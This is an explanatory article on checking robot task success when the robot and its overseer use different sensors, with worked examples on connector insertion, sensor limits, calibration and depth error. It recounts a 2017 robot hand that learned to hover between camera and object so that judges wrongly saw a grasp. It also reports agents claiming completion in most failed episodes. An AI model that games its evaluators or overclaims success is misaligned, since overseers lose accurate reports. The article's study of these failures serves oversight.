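# Checking task success when the overseer and the agent perceive through different sensors

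## How a robot and its overseer come to see the same task differently

A robot and its overseer usually get their information about a task from different sources. The robot has angle sensors in its joints, often a force sensor at the wrist, and one or more cameras. The overseer, meaning the person, program or institution that decides whether the task succeeded, may have only a video feed, a log file or the finished object. Judging success gets difficult when these sources disagree, and a wrong verdict can affect other robots. Many robots learn by imitating recorded attempts, and Bedi (2026) points out in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* that the success labels on those recordings usually come from the robot's own check. If that check labels a failed attempt a success, later robots can learn to copy the failure.

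### The grasping robot of 2017

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects using people's judgments of video clips instead of a hand-written formula for a good grasp. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the training loop. The agent starts by acting at random. Every so often, a person watches two clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. Software fits a scoring function to those picks, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) adjusts the agent to score higher.

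Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the arithmetic. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors who judged them spent three to five seconds on an average pair. The fitted function gives a score to what the agent observed and did at each moment. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the model predicts the judge's choice as follows:

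P(judge prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Fitting means adjusting the function until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The function takes the agent's observations and actions as input, but the choices come from a person looking at a picture. Anything the picture leaves out therefore can't affect the choices or the score fitted to them.

The robot hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding the object. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reproduces an animation in which the hand hovers near a yellow sphere without gripping it.

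The judges fell for this because a single camera flattens the scene. In the simplest model of a camera, a point that lies X to the side and Z in front appears at image position f·X/Z, where f is a constant of the lens. Doubling both X and Z leaves that position unchanged. A hand halfway to the ball can therefore cover the same pixels as a hand closed around it, and a clip of a second or two gives the viewer few other clues. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which retells the case from OpenAI's post, attributes the error to the single perspective. A second camera at a right angle to the first would have shown the gap between hand and ball.

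The training method had two provisions for unreliable judges. A judge could mark a pair of clips as impossible to compare, and the software then dropped the pair. The method also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Neither provision helps much here, because a judge fooled by the camera view has no reason to mark the pair as impossible to compare, and everyone who looks through that camera errs in the same direction rather than at random.

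The agent need not have had any notion of an evaluator to "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI's post puts it. Training strengthened whatever behaviour the judges preferred, and hovering in the right spot is easier to find by chance than a grasp. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy for the judges to estimate without changing what counted as a grasp. OpenAI says only that the lines addressed "this particular problem". That claim is appropriately limited, because an agent that trains against a visual judge may find other gaps in the judge's view.

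### A connector and a socket

Suppose a robot arm must push a connector, such as a USB plug, fully into a socket while an overseer watches through one fixed camera. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the insertion part of this task on a real arm with 15 connector types, using a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text) to choose the movements. An insertion counted only if the connector head reached its mechanical limit inside the socket; looking seated on camera was not enough. The arm succeeded in 136 of 150 trials.

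Partial insertion is a common failure. *ForceLDM* (2026), a study of a different robot controller, reports a USB plug that did not go all the way in and a VGA connector that the gripper released too early.

Suppose the socket is 12 mm deep. The **state** is how the world is, whether or not any sensor shows it. The part that matters here is how far the plug is inserted. An **observation** is what a sensor or person receives about the state, such as one video frame or one force reading. A **state estimate** is the agent's best guess of the state, computed from its observations and a model. In OpenAI's *Learning dexterity*, for example, a neural network uses video from three cameras to estimate the position and orientation of an object held by a robot hand called Dactyl. The developers also tested the hand with objects that had motion trackers inside, which let them distinguish vision errors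 from control errors.

The arm in the connector example can estimate depth without a camera by using **body sensing**, or proprioception, which measures the arm itself, such as its joint angles, speeds and motor currents. It computes the position of its fingertips from its joint angles and link lengths, then works out the position of the plug by assuming that the plug has not moved in its grip. If the fingers advance 12 mm while the plug slides back 2 mm between them, the arm estimates a depth of 12 mm when the actual depth is 10 mm. Shan and colleagues list slipping among the main causes of their failed insertions. Small housings give the finger pads too little to hold, and a harder grip would damage the touch sensor.

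The **success criterion** is the condition on the state that must hold for the task to count as done. In a simulated version of the task, the same researchers required a peg to be within 1 mm of the bottom of the hole and less than 2.5 mm off to the side. By a 1 mm rule the slipped plug fails, and if the robot logs it as done, that is a **false success**: an attempt that somebody or something records or reports as a success although it failed the criterion. A **missed success** is the reverse. The plug is fully home, a shadow at the rim looks like a gap, and the overseer writes down a failure. (*CodeActionBench* (2026) calls these "overclaims" and "underclaims" when the agent's own report makes the error.)

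A robot can report many false successes when its check is loose. Bedi collected 500 simulated peg insertions that had passed a check based on body sensing alone, and 159 of them (32%) had failed. Bedi had deliberately jittered the objects and varied their friction to provoke misses, so this figure doesn't indicate the rate on a working production line.

### What each sensor records

A colour camera shows the plug's shape and alignment, and sometimes how much of it is still sticking out. It does not measure force or show anything behind the nearest surface. Its resolution also matters. If 640 pixels span 64 cm of workbench, each pixel covers 1 mm, so a plug that is 1 mm short of fully seated differs from a seated one by a single pixel. With Micro USB, Shan and colleagues found the image too blurry for the agent to judge whether the plug was on the right surface or had jammed.

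A depth camera also measures the distance at each pixel, so it would probably have shown that the hand in the 2017 example was hovering. Like an ordinary camera, it records only the first surface in its line of sight, and it tends to measure thin or shiny parts, such as metal plugs, poorly.

Joint encoders measure the angle of each joint, which gives the position of the hand but no direct information about the object. However, if the encoders place the arm 5 mm behind its commanded position, something is probably in the way.

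A force sensor at the wrist measures the size and direction of the load, but not its cause or location. This makes the connector task hard to judge, because the plug meets resistance both when it reaches the end of the socket and when it hits the panel beside it. *CoTacWAM* (2026) makes this point, and its failure detector therefore uses the preceding history of force and motion to check whether the plug was making progress. Touch sensors on the fingers detect how the plug bends or loads the grip, but not what happens beyond the part they hold. Force readings may also be estimates themselves. Shan and colleagues warn their agent in its instructions that the reading can show force where there is no contact.

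A log holds the commands, times, readings and status flags that a programmer chose to store. It leaves out anything the sensors did not measure, and a line such as "insertion complete" may mean only that the program reached its last step.

Two attempts can end in the same state but differ in ways that a picture of that state doesn't show. When Shan and colleagues hid the wrist force readings from the agent in simulation, it inserted the peg in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 8 of 10 when it had the readings. With the readings, seven of the eight successful insertions happened while the agent was correcting its alignment. Without them, all seven needed the hard push that the instructions prescribed as a last step.

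### Four positions for the overseer

What the overseer can find out depends on where the overseer is.

A person beside the robot can walk round the bench, look into the gap from the side, tug the cable or try the connection. This position gives the overseer the most information, but it also costs the most. The overseer still can't tell what forces acted on the robot's wrist during the push unless the robot shares its readings.

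In the connector example, the overseer watches through its own camera, and the judges in 2017 were in roughly the same position. This is an advantage because the robot does not supply the pictures. But the robot still controls its arm, which can end up in front of the lens by accident or through training.

An overseer who watches the robot's camera feed sees the same images as the agent. Seeing the same images helps the overseer work out why the agent acted as it did, but it is a weaker way to check the outcome because the two share blind spots. If the gripper's fingers hide the plug from the wrist camera, neither can see it, and their agreement adds no independent evidence.

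Last, the overseer may read only the robot's report, which is text or a status flag that the robot produced from its own state estimate. Such reports can be badly wrong. In *RUIBench* (2026), the agent Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and another agent, Codex, did so in 70.9% of its own.

### Three causes of disagreement

When the robot reports a full insertion and the overseer disagrees, they may have **different information**. Each source can be accurate about what it measures, even if only one measures what is relevant to the question. The 2017 judges had an accurate image of the scene, but it left out the one distance that mattered. The remedy is another view or another kind of sensor, depending on the failure. In Bedi's simulated insertions, a detector that used only joint speeds caught 65% of the false successes, while one that used the object's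 position and size in the final image caught 94%. However, the failed pegs had ended up away from the socket, where they are easy to see in an image, and Bedi warns that even the joint-speed figure is optimistic because the simulator had no sensor noise. Video does much worse when the outcome depends on contact. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors built on vision-language models, and none scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly, on which guessing scores 0.50.

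The robot and its overseer may have **different errors**. Both measure the same quantity, here the depth of the plug, but at least one reading is wrong, perhaps because a camera has shifted on its mount or a force sensor has drifted from zero. Adding sensors may not resolve the disagreement. *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation* (2025) describes a robot that checks each step using both images and the position of its arm. Its designers expected these checks to conflict at times in precision work, and they had a vision-language model make the overall judgment. Someone still has to know which instrument tends to be wrong, and by how much. Repeating a measurement averages out random error but does not reduce an error that is the same every time.

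Or they may have **different ideas of what success means**, which better instruments can't resolve. Shan and colleagues scored their simulated tasks under two sets of rules. Only the end result counted when they compared their system with others. When they tested which parts of their own system mattered, a run also failed if the contact force stayed above 50 N for 0.2 seconds, and some tasks had tighter limits, such as 20 N on the tip of a pen. Their full system scored the same under both. One rival's sustained peak forces averaged 137 N across the tasks, which did not count against it under the first set of rules. An overseer who cares about the socket's solder joints would have marked some of those runs differently, even with a perfect view of them.

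One way to separate the causes is to ask whether the robot and overseer would still disagree if both knew the full state. If so, they disagree about the criterion for success and should settle that before adding sensors. If not, the disagreement comes from their information or from errors, which can be hard to tell apart. The slipped plug involved both. The encoders measured the fingers correctly but gave no information about the plug, and the software filled that gap with an assumption that was false in this case. Recalibrating the encoders would not have changed the estimate, but a touch sensor that registered the slip might have.

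## Defining success and finding which sensors can show it

An overseer needs a written success criterion before choosing instruments, because the criterion determines which differences the instruments have to detect. It should describe the physical state of the task rather than a sensor reading. For the connector task, "the plug is within 2 mm of the end of the socket" is a better criterion than "the wrist force reached 20 N", which a plug jammed against the rim also meets. The position criterion also still applies if somebody later replaces the force sensor with a camera. *TORL-VLA* (2026), a study of robots that learn from touch, defines success by outcomes, such as a latch that stays secured after release, rather than by force traces or the robot's internal signals, so the same test applies to every control method in the comparison.

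### Tolerance, time and damage

The tolerance should depend on how far in the plug must go for the connector to work. Suppose the electrical contacts meet once the plug is within 2 mm of the end. A plug that stops 1 mm short then works, so it should pass.

Small changes in a tolerance can change a comparison between robots. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a tool that checks simulated robots against conditions on quantities that change over time. In one task, a robot had to put two mugs on two plates, with the centre of each mug less than 30 mm from the centre of its plate. A control model called π0.5 passed 45 of 50 attempts. All five failures were within 4 mm of the threshold, with both mugs resting on their plates. Counting them as successes raises the model from 90% to 100%, equal to a rival that passed every attempt. The instruction mentioned only plates, so the 30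 mm rule was stricter than the request.

The tool found these cases because it computes a margin as well as a verdict. The margin is positive if the condition holds and negative if it fails, and its size is the distance from the threshold. For the connector, the margin in millimetres is:

margin = 2 − gap

The gap is the distance between the plug and the end of the socket. If a condition must hold throughout a period, its margin for that period is the smallest one that occurs during it. Suppose the gap is 0.5 mm while the gripper presses, but grows to 2.5 mm when the gripper lets go and the stiff cable pulls the plug back. The margin falls from 1.5 mm to −0.5 mm, so the attempt fails.

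That example counts as a failure only if the criterion covers the time after release, and some evaluations stop earlier. The evaluator in *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, records success when the task's condition first becomes true, although some of its multi-step tasks also require an earlier placement to have lasted until the final step. To see what early stopping can miss, Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran 47 attempts in which another control model had succeeded at the mug task, and let the robot continue for one more second. The goal held for the whole second in 16 of them. In one attempt, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again by 26.5 mm. Some of the 31 attempts that broke the one-second rule may still have ended well, since even a brief violation breaks it, but the original score could not show which.

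A persistence rule needs a length and a starting point. *EgoRecovery* (2026), a study of how robots recover from mistakes, requires the goal state to stay visually stable for at least three seconds after the last corrective action. In *RobotWorld*, a set of 84 simulated tasks, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) require a hovering drone to keep its load within all stability limits for at least the final two seconds, and any violation restarts the count. Their test for placing a mug also requires that the gripper has let go. They add that such checks work only at the evaluator's sampling rate. If the evaluator checks twice a second, a plug that pops out and back in between checks still passes.

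Damage is harder to define. A force limit is easy to write down, but it restricts the load on the parts and doesn't describe their condition afterwards. The result also depends on how long a force may exceed the limit. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit applied a 140 N contact limit to a task that involved switching on a stove, 47 of π0.5's 50 successful attempts broke it, usually only briefly. When they allowed forces above 140 N for up to half a second, as long as they stayed below 280 N, 12 attempts broke the limit. Neither count shows whether a stove button was damaged. If the overseer cares about bent contacts, the criterion should mention them, and a force limit can be a separate requirement.

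For the connector, a usable criterion is: *for three seconds after the gripper lets go, the plug stays within 2 mm of the end of the socket, and neither part has a bent contact, a crack or a broken solder joint.*

Before relying on a criterion, the overseer should try it on cases with known answers, including some just above and just below the threshold. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a paper on a simulator for factory tasks, reports running 32 scripted robot movements with predetermined outcomes through the simulator's checks, along with 205 smaller tests. It describes fixing a fault that made the software register a job as started when an object was only being carried past. The paper also warns that a pass covers only the encoded conditions, so a badly placed part can pass if no condition describes the defect.

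### A table of outcomes and sensors

The next step is to find out which sensors can show whether the criterion holds. In the section *11.1.1 Sensors* of the textbook *Planning Algorithms*, Steven LaValle treats a sensor as a function h that turns each state x into a reading y = h(x). States that produce the same reading form a group, and every possible state belongs to exactly one group. The smaller the groups, the more informative the sensor. The most informative sensor gives each state its own reading, and the least informative, which LaValle calls a null sensor, gives the same reading for every state. Most real sensors fall in between. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) likewise notes that several states typically share one observation when robots navigate by touch.

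A table can show these groups for a particular task. Each row is an outcome and each column is a sensor. A sensor cannot distinguish outcomes that have the same entry in its column. The table below uses the 12 mm socket and a camera whose pixels each cover 1 mm. It assumes that the robot pushes until the wrist force reaches 20 N and that the plug may slide back up to 2 mm in the grip. The numbers are illustrative.

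| Outcome | Success with a 2 mm tolerance? | Success with a 0.5 mm tolerance? | Fixed camera | Finger travel from joint encoders | Wrist force at end of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully seated | Yes | Yes | No clear gap | 12–14 mm | 20 N |
| 1 mm short | Yes | No | No clear gap | 11–13 mm | 20 N |
| Resting on the rim | No | No | Plug stands out by 12 mm | 0–2 mm | 20 N |
| Seated but damaged | No | No | No clear gap | 12–14 mm | 20 N |

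The final force reading can't distinguish between outcomes here, because the robot always stops at 20 N. The camera and the encoders can each detect when the plug is on the rim, but neither can distinguish a sound connection from a damaged one, or reliably distinguish a fully seated plug from one that is 1 mm short. For example, finger travel of 12.5 mm is consistent with either position, depending on how far the plug slipped.

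Whether this matters depends on the success criterion. With a 2 mm tolerance, a fully seated plug and one that is 1 mm short are both successes, so the overseer doesn't need to tell them apart, and damage is the only gap in the table. With a 0.5 mm tolerance, the plug that is 1 mm short is a failure, and the same camera can't judge depth well enough.

Combinations of sensors need their own columns, because each row covers many states. A touch sensor that measures only how far the plug slipped can't show how deep it went, and neither can finger travel alone. Subtracting the slip from the finger travel gives the depth, so the two together could separate the first two rows if both were accurate to a few tenths of a millimetre. A recording of the force during the whole push is also more useful than the last reading alone, because a spike might indicate damage. However, contacts can bend under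 an ordinary load, and a spike can occur without causing harm.

The entries should reflect the conditions during real attempts. Shan and colleagues found that the gripper's fingers could block the view from their other cameras when the plugs were small. If the fingers cover the socket in the connector example, the camera records the same picture for all four outcomes until the gripper moves away.

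Choosing the rows requires the same care, because the table covers only the failures someone listed. Past failures are a good place to start, followed by cases where each condition in the criterion in turn is false while the others hold, such as "seated but damaged."

### Why no rule can separate identical observations

The table exposes a limit that better software can't remove. Let a be a sound, fully seated connection and b a fully seated one with a bent contact inside. The camera produces the same image y for both, so h(a) = h(b) = y. Let d be any rule that turns an image into a verdict. Then:

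d(h(a)) = d(y) = d(h(b))

The rule gives a and b the same verdict, but one is a success and the other a failure, so the verdict is wrong for one of them. The proof makes no assumption about how d works, so it applies equally to a person, a simple threshold and a very capable vision model.

It is also possible to calculate how often the rule must be wrong. Suppose that a share p of the attempts that produce image y are successes. Calling them all successes is wrong in a share 1 − p of cases, and calling them all failures is wrong in a share p. A rule could also choose at random and answer "success" with probability q. Its error rate is then:

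p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

The error rate is linear in q, so its minimum is at either q = 0 or q = 1. It is therefore at least the smaller of p and 1 − p.

Suppose 200 attempts produce the same image, and 180 of the connections are sound and 20 are damaged. No rule that uses only the image can be wrong on less than 10% of these attempts. Accepting all 200 achieves this minimum but lets through 20 false successes. Rejecting all 200 misses 180 real successes, but might still be better if one damaged connector could start a fire. To get the minimum error rate across all attempts, the overseer multiplies the smaller of p and 1 − p for each observation by the share of attempts that produce it, then adds the results. If the 200 attempts were half of a batch of 400, they would contribute at least 5 percentage points to the batch's error rate.

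The image doesn't show p. Somebody has to estimate it by opening up a sample of the connectors or testing them in another way, and p may change with a new robot or plug supplier.

"Observation" in this argument means everything the overseer receives. Two attempts with the same final image may differ earlier in the video, and an overseer with the whole video can use that difference. Real readings vary from one attempt to the next, so two states seldom give exactly the same image. The calculation still works if p is the share of successes at each possible reading. The unavoidable error grows as the readings from successes and failures overlap more.

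*Sensor selection for detecting deviations from a planned itinerary* (Rahmani, Shell and O'Kane, 2021) applies the same idea to whole sequences of events. In the paper's problem, an agent announces a set of permitted routes through a building, and an overseer must decide afterwards whether the agent kept to them. A set of sensors is sufficient only if no permitted route produces the same sequence of sensor events as a forbidden one. In one floor plan, a single presence sensor in a window between two rooms switches on when the agent enters either room, so it can't by itself confirm which one the agent entered.

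They also looked for the smallest sufficient set of sensors. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, but their algorithm could handle cases of moderate size. Sometimes even all the available sensors together are insufficient. An overseer can check a table with four rows by hand. Each success has to differ from each failure in at least one column, and any success and failure that match in every column are a blind spot.

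### How many false successes joint data can reveal

Bedi measured how much two kinds of sensing reveal about false successes. In a simulator, two robot arms either handed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi moved and turned the objects slightly at random and varied their friction, so that some attempts failed for physical reasons. The true outcome came from the simulator, and the robot's verdict came from a simple check based on body sensing. Bedi kept 500 attempts per task that had passed this check. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 insertions had actually failed.

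Bedi trained two detectors for each task to find the failures. The body-sensing detector used 39 statistics about the speeds of the arms' twelve joints, while the vision detector used only three numbers describing the object's position and size in the final image. Bedi tested the detectors on 150 attempts per task that were not in the training data.

| Task | Detector | False successes caught | Real successes correctly kept |
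|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Body sensing | 97% | 97% |
| Cube transfer | Vision | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Body sensing | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Vision | 94% | 99% |

The percentages come from small counts. In cube transfer, body sensing caught 69 of 71 false successes and vision caught 70. In peg insertion, body sensing caught 31 of 48 and vision caught 45. The difference in peg insertion is real, but with only 48 cases, body sensing's 65% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 77%.

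Because the simulator had no sensor noise, the body-sensing detector could rely on tiny differences, and Bedi therefore treats its figures as upper bounds. In the first 100 steps of the cube task, the joint-speed measure averaged 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones. A detector can use a difference of 0.001 only if the values within each group vary little, and in this simulator their standard deviation was also about 0.001. If sensor noise raised the standard deviation to 0.01, the difference would be only a tenth of that, and the two groups would overlap almost completely. In the next 100 steps the difference was about 0.007, so noise of that size would not hide it entirely.

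The scripted controller is another reason for caution because it knew the peg's true position and steered towards it, so a displaced peg changed the arm's path. Those changes were correlated with whether the insertion later succeeded, so the detector could have learned to predict success from the arm's path without detecting the peg's final position. A robot that repeated one fixed movement wouldn't give this clue. Bedi also used only one random seed (the number that sets a simulation's random choices), so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

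The score for cube transfer was high because the failures changed the weight on the arm, which affected its joints. Bedi notes that these were ordinary execution failures that a loose check had mislabelled. A harder test would move the object within the gripper without disturbing the arm, as happens with the slipped plug. If the joint data were then the same for successes and failures, the limit in the previous section would apply, and no detector could use that data to tell them apart.

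The vision result is also narrow in scope. The failed pegs were all away from the socket, so the 94% doesn't measure how well a camera would detect a plug that stopped 1 mm short or had a bent contact.

### When no sensor shows the criterion

If a success and a failure match in every column, the overseer can **add a sensor** that separates that particular pair. A sharper camera could measure the last millimetre of the gap, but it would not reveal a bent contact inside the housing, whereas an electrical test might. *UniviewVLA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a well-chosen addition. A simulated robot succeeded in 4% of its attempts to operate a switch that its two usual cameras could barely see. A third camera with a clear view of the switch raised this to 16%. Across six tasks with hidden objects, the average success rate rose from 40% to 66%. These figures measure how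 well the robot acted, not how well anyone judged its work. Even with the third camera, the robot failed most of its attempts at the switch, so seeing the relevant object may be only part of the difficulty.

The overseer can also **add an action that reveals the state**. For example, a gentle tug on the cable would pull a plug off the rim but leave a seated one in place. Two states that looked alike before the tug can look different afterward, even with the same sensors.

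The remaining option is to **weaken the claim** until the available sensors can support it. With the fixed camera alone, the overseer could record "the plug entered the socket and showed no visible gap for three seconds after release". This is a weaker claim than "the plug is seated and undamaged", and the record should use the weaker wording so nobody later counts these attempts as sound connections. Loosening the tolerance is acceptable only if the connector still works at the new limit. If a plug has to be within 0.5 mm to make contact, camera-based verdicts under a 2 mm rule would match the written criterion, but connectors that don't work would pass.

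## Comparing measurements taken by different sensors

Suppose the robot's joint encoders place the tip of the plug 12 mm from where the overseer's depth camera places it. One of them may be wrong about the plug's position, but the difference may also come from clocks that don't match, a camera that points slightly off its assumed direction, or ordinary measurement error. To find out, the overseer can match the times of the readings, convert them to the same coordinates, list the errors that remain, and test whether the difference is larger than those errors would normally produce. The test comes last because an uncorrected clock or alignment error can look like a real disagreement.

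### Matching the clocks

Two readings of a moving object are comparable only if they refer to the same moment. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s and the camera's timestamps are off by 80 ms, the two positions will differ even if both sensors are perfect:

0.25 m/s × 0.080 s = 0.020 m = 20 mm

The clocks themselves may differ, or the computer may stamp each video frame when it arrives rather than when the camera took it.

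The easiest remedy is to measure after the arm stops, when a timing error no longer causes a position error. This suits the connector task, because its success criterion covers the three seconds after the gripper lets go. The overseer should still check that the plug is at rest, since a stiff cable can keep moving it after the arm has stopped.

Sometimes the overseer needs readings from during the movement, for example to find out when the plug slipped. The arm can then make a few abrupt stops, and software can find the time shift that best lines up the two recordings. If the sensors take readings at different moments, software can also predict where the object was at a common time. *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) predicts each road vehicle's position at the time of the radar reading, then compares that position with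 the reading. The prediction adds error, which grows with the length of time it covers.

### Converting to one coordinate frame

A camera measures positions relative to its lens, while joint encoders give positions relative to the robot's base. Software converts a point p measured by the camera into the robot's coordinates with a rotation and a shift:

p′ = R·p + t

R is a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how the camera is turned relative to the base, and t is the position of the lens measured from the base. Calibration means finding R and t. A common method is to fix a marker to the gripper, move it to perhaps 20 places across the work area, and record each place with both the camera and the encoders. A program then finds the R and t that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the paired positions. A few places should be kept out of the fit and used for testing, because the error at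 the fitted places is usually lower than the error elsewhere.

Small errors in angle matter a lot. If the assumed direction of the camera is wrong by an angle θ, a point at distance D ends up in the wrong place by about D × tan θ. For 0.5° at 1.2 m:

1,200 mm × 0.0087 ≈ 10 mm

That could account for most of the 12 mm difference at the start of this section. The same angle causes an error of only 5 mm at 0.6 m, whereas a mistake in t shifts every point by the same amount. Moving the marker towards and away from the camera therefore helps distinguish the two errors.

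Taking more readings doesn't remove a calibration error. In *Tutorial on Multisensor Management and Fusion Algorithms for Target Tracking*, Kalandros, Trailović and colleagues explain that imperfect knowledge of a sensor's location causes an error common to all its measurements. They describe remedies that estimate the sensor's relative location along with the object's position.

Calibrating a camera against the robot can also hide the robot's own measurement errors. If a joint encoder has a constant offset, the fit absorbs part of it into R and t, and the camera and robot may then give the same wrong position. Placing some markers at points measured with a separate instrument would expose the error.

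For the connector, the overseer can avoid most of this error by measuring the gap between plug and socket within one camera's data, because a misaligned camera shifts both parts by almost the same amount. If the parts are 12 mm apart, a 0.5° rotation moves one relative to the other by only about 0.1 mm, compared with the 10 mm error in absolute position.

### Listing the errors that remain

An error budget lists everything that could make a reading wrong, and by how much. The examples below use this section's values and the slipping plug from earlier.

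| Source of error | Size | Does averaging more readings help? |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms clock offset at 0.25 m/s | 20 mm while moving, none at rest | No |
| Camera angle wrong by 0.5°, object at 1.2 m | 10 mm sideways | No |
| Stereo matching error of 0.1 pixel at 1.2 m | 4 mm towards or away from the camera | Only if it varies randomly between frames |
| Plug slips in the grip | Up to 2 mm along the plug | No |

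The overseer should correct known errors, such as a measured clock offset, and carry forward only the remaining uncertainty. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the **standard error**, the standard deviation of the error in a reading or estimate. For independent errors along the same axis, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, so the largest usually accounts for most of the total. Standard errors of 4 mm and 1 mm combine to 4.1 mm, so eliminating the smaller one would barely help.

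### How depth error grows with distance

The 4 mm figure in the table comes from the geometry of a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. The camera finds the same feature in both images and measures how far it shifts between them. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and s the shift in pixels, the depth is z = f·B/s. A small error in the shift therefore causes this error in depth:

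depth error ≈ z² × matching error / (f × B)

Take a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, lenses 60 mm apart and a matching error of 0.1 pixel. At 1.2 m:

1,200² × 0.1 / (600 × 60) = 4 mm

At 0.6 m the error is 1 mm, because halving the distance quarters the error. In a paper on calibrating its RealSense cameras, Intel rearranges the formula to convert a measured depth error into a matching error in pixels, which allows a fairer comparison between cameras at different distances.

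Measurements on a real robot roughly follow this pattern. In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) mounted a short-range stereo camera on a robot's wrist and pointed it at a small patch of table. They fitted a flat plane to the depth readings and measured how far the readings scattered around it. At 12.5 cm, the scatter was 0.17 mm. At 62.5 cm, five times as far, it was 2.71 mm, which is 16 times as much, compared with the 25 times that a pure square law would give.

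This method measures noise but not bias. If every reading were 5 mm too far away, the fitted plane would move back by 5 mm and the scatter would stay the same. An overseer who needs the actual distance should also compare the camera's readings with a known distance, as Rustler, Volprecht and Hoffmann did in *Empirical Comparison of Four Stereoscopic Depth Sensing Cameras for Robotics Applications* (2025). They tested four stereo cameras on flat surfaces, a plastic doll and household objects. The RealSense D435, the best at distances up to a metre, kept its error under 1 cm in every scenario. That accuracy may be good enough for finding a mug, but it doesn't establish that the camera can be used to check a 2 mm tolerance.

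Lighting also changes these figures. In *Event Spectroscopy* (2025), bright external light raised a RealSense camera's error by 44% when the camera projected dots to help with matching, and by 56% when it used plain stereo. Cameras that measure depth by timing reflected light performed about the same in dim and bright conditions.

### Why glass, shiny metal and thin edges cause trouble

The stereo formula assumes that the camera has matched the right features, but this assumption often fails for glass and polished metal. Through glass, both lenses record the background, and on metal they record reflections whose positions depend on the viewpoint. The software may find no match and leave a hole in the depth image, or it may match the wrong features and return a plausible but false distance.

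Other kinds of depth camera have related problems. A time-of-flight camera measures how long light takes to return, and light can pass through glass and reflect off whatever is behind it. *Multi-Modal Dataset Acquisition for Photometrically Challenging Object* (2023) describes glass as undetectable to these sensors. A structured-light camera projects a pattern and calculates depth from how the pattern bends. According to *LD-SLRO* (2026), bright highlights on shiny surfaces can overexpose the image, and light that bounces from one shiny patch to another distorts the pattern.

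At an object's edge, a single pixel can receive light from both the object and the background. A time-of-flight camera may then report a point in the empty space between them, called a flying pixel. *Color-Guided Flying Pixel Correction in Depth Images* (2024) calls these "confident depth measurements at incorrect depths", so the camera's confidence score won't necessarily reveal them. Flying pixels matter for the connector because the rim of the socket and the end of the plug are both edges.

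An average error over a whole image can hide larger errors at sharp changes in depth, because few pixels lie there. In the test images of *Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?* (2026), these edge pixels made up only 1.7% of the total. One method that estimates depth from a single image had an average error of 7.5% at edge pixels and 3.7% elsewhere. A stereo method, libSGM, produced false in-between points at only 1.1% of edge pixels because it discarded doubtful matches, but it returned a depth for only 45% of those pixels.

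Rasool and colleagues also measured holes, which are pixels with no valid depth. Holes made up 17.5% of their wrist camera's pixels at the closest range and as many as 22.1% at middle distances. In simulated tasks, holes reduced the success of robot control programs far more than noise did. Adding depth to colour images raised success by about ten percentage points, and most of that gain remained at 20 times the camera's normal noise. Holes covering about a sixth of the wrist image removed any detectable gain. Filling the holes from neighbouring pixels and marking them as valid restored most of the gain.

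That repair is risky for an overseer because a filled pixel is a guess, and one based on the surrounding panel could hide the gap that the overseer wants to measure. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) makes a similar point about robot navigation, where an invented surface can be more dangerous than a reading marked as unreliable. Software that fills holes can at least report how uncertain each value is, as Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) do in *UA-Depth*. The overseer can then leave the most doubtful pixels out of the check.

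Colour images don't solve the problem either. *StereoPolicy* (2026) reports that a glass cup could vanish partly or completely from depth video while a robot lifted it. A controller that used pairs of colour images instead hung the cup on a rack in only 3 of 20 trials. In *Monocular One-Shot Metric-Depth Alignment for RGB-Based Robot Grasping* (2025), a method that estimates depth from a colour image had an average error of about 23 mm on transparent objects standing on a table. The researchers measured the correct distances by replacing each transparent object with an opaque one of the same shape in the same position. An overseer could test a camera on a shiny plug the same way, by comparing its measurements with those of a matt copy in the same socket.

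### How a Kalman filter can reveal a fault

Robots rarely rely on a single reading, and many combine readings with a **Kalman filter**, a program that keeps a running estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The filter predicts the next reading, compares it with the actual one, and corrects the estimate.

Suppose the filter estimates that the plug is 8 mm into the socket and the arm is advancing at 5 mm/s. After 0.2 seconds, it predicts a depth of 9 mm. This prediction has a standard error of 0.3 mm, so its variance (the square of the standard error) is P = 0.09 mm². A sensor with a standard error of 0.4 mm, and thus a variance of R = 0.16 mm², then reads 9.5 mm.

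The prediction error, which engineers call the innovation, is 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 mm. Both the prediction and the reading are uncertain, so the expected variance of the difference is:

S = P + R = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 mm²

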